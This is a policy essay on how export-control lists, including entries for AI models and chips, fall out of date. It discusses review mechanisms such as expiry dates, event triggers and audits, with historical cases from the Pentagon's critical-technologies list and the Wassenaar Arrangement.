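If a control has an expiry date, inaction ends it instead of keeping it in place. The American control on AI for satellite images worked this way, because BIS put it in a one-year temporary category in 2020. The entry covered only programs that did all four of these things: let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses in an image; adjusted the samples for scale, colour and rotation; trained a deep convolutional neural network on them; and used the network to find similar objects. Exporting such a program anywhere except Canada required a licence.

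BIS could renew the entry twice because the United States had proposed the control to a multilateral group. The entry lapsed in January 2023 without anyone having to campaign for its repeal. By then its wording was also becoming outdated, because it did not cover software that trained only vision transformers, a rival design for image analysis that Google researchers had introduced in late 2020.

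This was a sensible use of an expiry date, but the control ended because other governments hadn't agreed to it, not because officials had found that the software had become harmless. An expiry date can also leave a control in place too long if renewal becomes routine, as it has for American invention secrecy orders, most of which are renewals. Officials should have to answer the four questions again before each extension.

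Wassenaar members occasionally do something similar with a *validity note*, which sets an end date for a single item. They use one when they need to change the wording quickly but haven't had time to consider all the effects. Only three were active in 2012, covering equipment for intercepting mobile phones, a kind of information security that doesn't use cryptography, and a type of semiconductor laser. An entry for AI models would be an obvious candidate for one.

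With an **event trigger**, officials must review an entry within, say, 30 days of a specified event. Useful triggers would include the release of an open-weight model that passes the threshold and the sale of a product just below it. If BIS had agreed to look at any chip within 5 per cent of a limit, it would have reviewed both the H20 and the RTX 4090 D. Triggers suit AI well because important releases don't follow a calendar. But they depend on someone watching for the event, and they miss slow changes that never produce one.

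**Continuous review** goes furthest. The British and American institutes published results for Kimi K3 within a week of its release, so testers can supply the evidence quickly enough. The law is slower, and BIS took eight months over the marine toxins. An agency can avoid this delay by fixing the method in the rule and publishing only the new value, as the Energy Department plans to do each year with its battery figures. For AI models, the rule might set the threshold a fixed margin above the best open-weight model's score on a named test, with a new figure every quarter. Exporters would then know how the threshold is calculated before they know its next value.

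The best arrangement for AI would combine these methods. An agency could check scarcity every quarter, review an entry early when a trigger occurs, and reconsider all four questions once a year. A new entry for models would lapse after 12 months unless the annual review supported it.

### Certainty for business and time for staff

Companies reasonably object that frequent changes make planning hard. A chip takes years to design, and a firm that builds one to fit today's threshold may find it illegal by the time it reaches customers. Even a small change to the EU list means exporters must check their product records again, as AEB advises its customers to do after each update.

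Much of the harm that rule changes do to companies comes from surprise, which a regular calendar reduces. The EU announces its changes in September and applies them in November. But the US letter of April 2025 restricting exports of Nvidia's H20 chip arrived outside any cycle, and Nvidia said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. Companies also don't always want fewer reviews. Goodman and his colleagues called for a review of the supercomputer threshold at least every 12 months, because they found that officials tended to put off reviewing it until companies pressed hard, and that manufacturers were held to outdated figures in the meantime.

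In October 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the department would probably update its new chip rules at least annually. BIS has since amended them often, including in January 2025, January 2026 and November 2026. But the January 2026 rule still used the 2023 thresholds to decide which chips needed a licence, even though the fastest chips had become far more powerful. That may have been deliberate, since a fixed limit holds China further behind the leading edge each year. If so, a published review would have let companies plan for it. Without such a review, frequent amendments disrupt companies as much as a yearly cycle would and are much harder to predict.

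The objection about staff time is harder to answer. Wassenaar's experts often spend six weeks a year in discussion. The largest members send ten or more people, which adds up to at least 60 weeks of staff time per delegation, not counting the preparation of proposals. Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely send anyone. The people who can judge an entry on AI are also the ones an agency needs to test models and decide on licences.

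A legal duty to review doesn't guarantee that an agency will have those people. Congress ordered yearly assessments of how exports of sensitive technology were affecting national security, and in 2002 the auditors found that the Defense Department had not completed them. If an agency has to examine every entry every year, its staff will probably copy most of last year's answers. The agency would do better to rank entries by how quickly the technology is changing. An entry for a machine tool that has barely changed in a decade can wait three or four years, which leaves time to examine the few entries on chips and models properly.

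## How lists fall behind despite review

For more than 30 years, US law required the Defense Department to keep a list of militarily critical technologies. Hundreds of experts worked on it, but the export officials who were supposed to use it mostly ignored it. Missed updates were part of the problem, but even in the early years, when the department revised the list annually, it was too vague to help anyone decide on a licence.

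### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The idea came from a task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), argued that the United States should worry less about selling products and more about passing on the know-how to design and make them. A country that learns how to build jet engines, instead of just buying one, can go on to build better ones. The task force added that nobody can take know-how back after releasing it, which is also true of model weights.

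Bucy's group wanted tight control of detailed design and manufacturing instructions, products sold with extensive technical teaching, and "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes a production line. It also wanted the government to stop controlling products with no direct military significance, so officials could concentrate on the rest.

Congress endorsed this approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, as Wallerstein and Snyder (1991) recount in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*. The Act told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies and the Commerce Department to add them to its own control list. Bucy's group had studied only four industries, but the Defense Department tried to cover everything. The public version of its list, released in November 1984, had 20 categories of know-how, plus equipment, materials and technical data. One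 item was simply "artificial intelligence technology", according to Halloran (1984) in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*.

The Defense Department used the list to advise Commerce on what to control, but the list itself did not legally prohibit any exports. Commerce told auditors as early as 1982 that the advice was not specific enough to use. At its height the list ran to more than 680 documents, according to the DoD Inspector General (2016). *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, an article in a materials-science magazine, described it as an "ever-growing list of virtually every high technology known" and incorrectly said that US controls prohibited the export of everything on it.

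GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that nine of the list's 20 sections had not changed since 1996, though the department aimed to revise each one every four years. Volunteer experts drafted the updates, and 20 parts of the department were supposed to validate them, but of the 19 GAO interviewed, eight said they lacked the expertise and five never commented. The programme's managers counted 30 days of silence as agreement and took the small number of comments as a sign that the process was working well. The Air Force had told its staff in 1996 not to use the list for export decisions.

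The department responded by doubling the programme's budget to $4 million and promising to revise every section every two years. In 2009 it updated 15 of them. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reports that the budget then fell to about $1.5 million and the updates stopped in 2011. By then no section met the two-year rule. The sections on information systems and information security, where the technology changes fastest, had received one full update in six years. In a companion list of emerging technologies, the biology pages dated from 1999.

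Defense Department export officials told GAO that they hardly missed the list, because they relied on their own 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists. An official from the list programme objected that this left no record for later decisions and no guarantee that two similar cases would get the same answer. The objection is fair, but a good engineer's current opinion is still more useful than an old datasheet. The people who did miss the list worked on other things, such as protecting weapons against reverse engineering. The department's counter-espionage service decided to write its own reference.

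### What replaced it

In 2015 the Defense Department asked to be relieved of its duty to maintain the list. The Commerce Department did not support the request because it feared this would complicate the yearly renewal of the export-control law, so the duty remained. The following year the Inspector General called the list ineffective. By then, export officials were instead using the Commerce Control List and the US Munitions List, which the Pentagon's experts were meant to improve.

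Congress ordered a new list in the defence act for 2019, the same law that contains Section 1758. It covers weapons programmes, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas. In *DOD Critical Technologies*, GAO expected the new process to be more specific about which parts of a programme need protection and how to protect them. The Department of Defense sent its 2020 list to other agencies in January 2021 and said it would repeat this every year. But in November 2024 it still had no measures of whether the protection worked, nearly four years after agreeing, with reservations, that it needed some.

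The department also keeps a shorter list of its own research priorities. According to *Pentagon CTO unveils trimmed critical technology list* (Maher, 2025), its research chief cut that list in November 2025 from 14 areas to six, one of which is "applied artificial intelligence". This list is much easier to shorten because removing an area doesn't lift any export restrictions.

### Delays in adopting agreed changes

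A control list can be out of date even when governments have agreed on the correction. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement promise to adopt its changes as soon as possible, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) shows that the United States took more than 14 months to finish adopting the decisions of December 2021.

| Decided at Wassenaar | Adopted by | Changes | In force | Delay |
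|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | United States | Four new controls on emerging technologies | August 2022 | 8 months |
| December 2021 | United States | Nearly all the rest | 24 February 2023 | Over 14 months |
| December 2021 | United States | Higher threshold for computers | 14 March 2023 | 15 months |
| December 2024 at the latest | European Union | 2025 update | November 2025 | At least 11 months |
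| December 2025 | European Union | 2026 update | 20 November 2026 | Over 11 months |

The EU's delay is shorter and more regular, but still close to a year. These delays can hurt exporters as well as security. In December 2021 the members agreed to stop controlling fluorinated silicone fluids, because countries outside the group could now make them. An American company selling the fluids remained under the old control for another 14 months, while a competitor in a member state that acted faster no longer faced it.

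The United States moved fastest on the four additions. The increase in the computer threshold came last, partly because the law requires a report to Congress 60 days beforehand. The comparison is imperfect because the February rule also tightened a few entries, but it fits the pattern that governments add controls more readily than they relax them.

### Russia's veto at Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus, so any member can block a new entry or keep an obsolete one on the list. Russia became a member, although Wassenaar's predecessor, CoCom, was a group of Western allies that withheld technology from the Soviet bloc. When CoCom's 17 members began designing a successor in 1993, one of their aims was to ease Russia's access to Western technology, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

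Other members want some controls partly because Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia can veto those controls. SIPRI reports that a Russian veto prevented agreement on several additions to the lists. Russia has also blocked new members, including Montenegro, whose government says it has met all the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

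The group still updates its lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) described progress on them at the first plenary since the pandemic, and its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) said that members had updated them again. SIPRI calls the recent changes incremental. Members can correct a definition or adjust a threshold that matters little to Russia, but they can't count on adding anything that would hurt it.

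WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that American and European officials discussed in January 2024 whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it. Under the consensus rule, Russia could presumably veto its own expulsion. Governments have mostly carried on without it. In September 2024 the United States listed quantum computers and some advanced chip-making equipment without waiting for Wassenaar. It also let companies send these items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, which gave allies a reason to adopt such controls.

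SIPRI found that the EU and a growing number of states had adopted controls on items that members had proposed at Wassenaar but could not agree on. For example, the EU's 2026 update included commitments that its member states had accepted beyond the agreed decisions, according to The Brussels Times. The new entries cover some advanced computing chips, equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, and machines that clean silicon wafers one at a time.

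This gets around the veto but covers fewer countries. India and Turkey, for instance, belong to Wassenaar but don't have to adopt a control that other members adopt outside it. Wording and dates can also differ between countries, so an exporter with factories in three of them may face three versions of one entry. There is also no shared yearly meeting at which someone could propose removing these controls. States that adopt a control together outside Wassenaar would do well to agree on a date for reviewing it.

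The approach suits chip-making equipment best, because only a few countries make the most advanced machines. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) want the US government to persuade those countries to help keep the equipment from China. Such a coalition could do much less about AI models, because Chinese developers already publish strong ones.

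For AI software, Brockmann of SIPRI suggests adding entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, to the Wassenaar or EU control lists. The EU seems more realistic while Russia can veto changes at Wassenaar. But a faster procedure would not settle which military and security uses of AI deserve the strictest controls, and Brockmann notes that states still have no clear shared norms on this.

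### Why agencies leave old entries in place

**Too few technical staff.** In the early 2000s, the Pentagon's critical-technologies programme had about $2 million a year to follow 20 technology fields worldwide. The Army alone spent about $1.7 billion on science and technology research in 2005, and its officials told GAO that their own people were better placed to follow foreign work. Experts joined the programme's working groups voluntarily and dropped out when their main jobs became busy. A funding increase after 2006 brought most sections up to date within three years, and a later cut stopped the work almost at once. This is fairly strong evidence that money mattered, but a lack of money doesn't explain why Commerce found the list too unspecific in 1982, when the Pentagon was revising it every year.

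Agencies with opposed missions also slow revision. The Defense Department tries to preserve a military lead, while Commerce must also consider exporters. In 1985 President Reagan ordered the Defense Department to review some licence applications for 15 Western countries alongside Commerce. Applications took longer and officials refused slightly more of them, but GAO questioned whether the second review improved the decisions. Route Fifty's *U.S. defense technologies put at risk by bureaucratic turf wars* (2009) describes later GAO findings that disagreements between agencies were hampering inspections and prosecutions. The State Department had a backlog of more than 10,000 licence applications at the end of the 2006 budget year, and neither it nor Commerce had systematically assessed whether its controls worked. Officials with a backlog of applications are unlikely to volunteer to review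 old entries on the list.

Agencies with opposed missions can catch each other's mistakes. An agency that worries about lost sales can notice when a defence agency has drawn an entry too broadly, and a defence agency can notice when industry has persuaded Commerce to weaken one. Their disagreements do harm mainly when no one has the authority to settle them or a deadline for doing so.

**Entries are easier to add than to remove.** In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed controls on technical data for four manufacturing processes. The entry had not changed since 1996, though all four processes had since become common in industry, in products such as golf clubs and cars. BIS also deleted an entry for steel military helmets that had contained only a note since 2014, when the agency moved the actual control elsewhere.

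The law behind the US Munitions List requires a periodic review to find items that no longer belong there. The State Department says it finds these items through comments from the public and other agencies, companies' questions about which rules apply, and its own monitoring of technology (Federal Register, 2025). These methods work best for items that someone is still trying to sell.

Adding an entry can also be hard, as the slow output of Section 1758 shows. The imbalance is greatest where an addition places no burden on the agency. The Pentagon's experts had little reason to stop adding datasheets, because a new datasheet didn't require any company to get a licence.

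Fear of blame probably contributes, though the direct evidence is thin. If an official removes an item and it turns up in an enemy missile, investigators can identify who approved the removal, but nobody can trace a lost sale to the official who kept an unnecessary control. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* expressed this attitude during the Cold War, calling controls "far more important" than the small losses in exports. But it accepted that a control serves no purpose if the Soviet bloc could get a truly comparable item elsewhere and nobody could prevent it.

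The 1987 findings of a National Academies panel, published in *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, fit this explanation. The panel estimated that as much as half of American non-military manufactured exports needed a validated licence. One-third of the applications in its sample for exports to friendly countries concerned goods that other CoCom members could send even to the Soviet bloc without the group's approval. The United States rarely refused to license such goods to anyone, but companies still had to apply. Officials spent about as long on the less sensitive applications as on the more sensitive ones. A US customs officer abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs." Caution or inertia may explain why these controls lasted, and the panel's figures can't distinguish between them.

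Industry lobbying affects which entries get attention. Computer makers have pressed for looser rules for decades. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a news report from 1988, describes executives and scientists lobbying the incoming Bush administration over controls they thought helped foreign competitors. The 2023 rule shows the effect of such attention. It raised the main threshold for computers from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, a measure of computing speed, because new servers were approaching the old figure. It also raised several limits on sharing computer know-how with foreign staff to levels that industry groups had recommended, including one that rose from 40 to 175. By contrast, the entries for manufacturing processes that had come into use in the golf-club business had gone unrevised since 1996.

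Companies often know before officials do that a threshold is out of date, so the agency needs to hear from them. But they have no reason to report an entry that is too weak, or one that mainly burdens a competitor. An agency that revises its list only when companies complain will tend to loosen the entries that matter to large exporters and neglect the others. It can correct some of this by also reviewing a few randomly chosen entries each year.

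The Pentagon kept its list secret until 1984. According to a memorandum released with the public version, secrecy had made the list less useful and raised "unjustified fears" about its scope. Even then the department withheld the military reason for each item, so outsiders had no basis for arguing that an item should be removed.

Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking the department's estimates of what the controls achieved. A 1985 study for the department estimated that the controls denied the Soviet Union savings of $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year. The study based this on 79 rejected licence applications out of 2,000 and did not check whether the Soviets could obtain the technology elsewhere. The Academies' panel asked for the supporting data but never received them. More recently, GAO relied on classified or sensitive information when it marked its three 2013 recommendations as implemented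 (GAO). The problem may well be fixed, but the public cannot check.

Officials had one good reason for secrecy, because an adversary may be able to learn what performance to aim for from figures precise enough to guide an engineer. Commerce staff and the engineers who protect weapons against tampering told GAO that the list needed more specific figures, and that such a list would have to be at least partly classified. This argument is much stronger for an agency's internal reference than for a legal control list, which exporters have to be able to read.

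### Remedies and the objections to them

The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) argues that guarding narrow lists of technology areas no longer works because of how companies now develop technologies and build them into new products. It recommends that the government rely less on lists and concentrate on managing particular risks. For example, an agency might start with the risk that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals, then compare a licence requirement with faster software repairs, checks on customers, or help for hospital staff. An agency that starts by deciding whether to list a model may never consider the last three options.

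Risk management is a good way to decide what to do about a technology, but it can't replace the legal list. An exporter needs to know before shipping whether a product requires a licence, and can't learn that from advice to manage the risk. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models came close to control by risk assessment without a list entry, and it took effect with almost no warning. Risk management also gives officials more discretion, which makes their decisions harder to predict and check. An agency can combine the two approaches by using risk assessment to choose its list entries and recording the risk each entry is supposed to reduce. When that risk goes away or another measure handles it better, the reviewer has a reason to delete the entry.

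Removal targets would address the imbalance between adding and deleting entries. An agency might have to delete one entry for each new one, or review a tenth of the list every year with deletion as the default. But a simple count is easy to satisfy. The only complete entry that BIS deleted in the 2023 rule was the one for helmets, which was already empty. That deletion would have counted towards a target without freeing anyone from a licence requirement. The useful deletions, for silicone fluids and old manufacturing processes, were parts of larger entries and would not have counted. A strict quota could also push officials to remove something dangerous in a year when the list had few obsolete entries. Requiring agencies to justify keeping each old entry would be safer than a quota, provided that a different official wrote the justification each year.

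GAO's reports are evidence that outside audits help, though not for long. After the 2006 audit, the Defense Department agreed with the recommendations but said it planned no new action. It later raised the budget and revised most of the list, then let the improvement lapse. Auditors can find an overdue section or a reviewer who never replied, but they are less able to judge whether a threshold for lasers is right, and they can't appropriate the money to fix it. An audit would probably do more if Congress received it before setting the programme's budget. It should also include independent engineers' checks on a sample of entries, since a list can be updated on time and still be wrong.

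Agencies could also publish their reasons for each listing. Wallerstein and Snyder wrote in 1991 that Congress had, since 1949, largely exempted decisions about what goes on the US dual-use list from the usual rules on public comment and made them almost immune from court review. Section 1758 now requires notice and comment for the technologies it covers, but much of the list falls outside it. For every entry, an agency could state what danger it addresses, when someone last checked foreign availability, and what evidence would justify removing it.

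Officials may object that publishing the reason for a control can reveal a military weakness, or that lawyers will quote it against them. The risk of revealing a weakness justifies a classified annex for some entries. Letting lawyers quote the reasons is partly the purpose of publishing them, though it could lead cautious officials to write reasons too vague to use. A fixed form would make that harder if it required a date and either a named foreign product or a statement that officials looked and found none. BIS already gives such reasons when it removes a control. In its 2023 notice, it explained the decision on silicone fluids in a few sentences about who else could make them. An exporter could have used the same information years earlier to ask why the control was still there.
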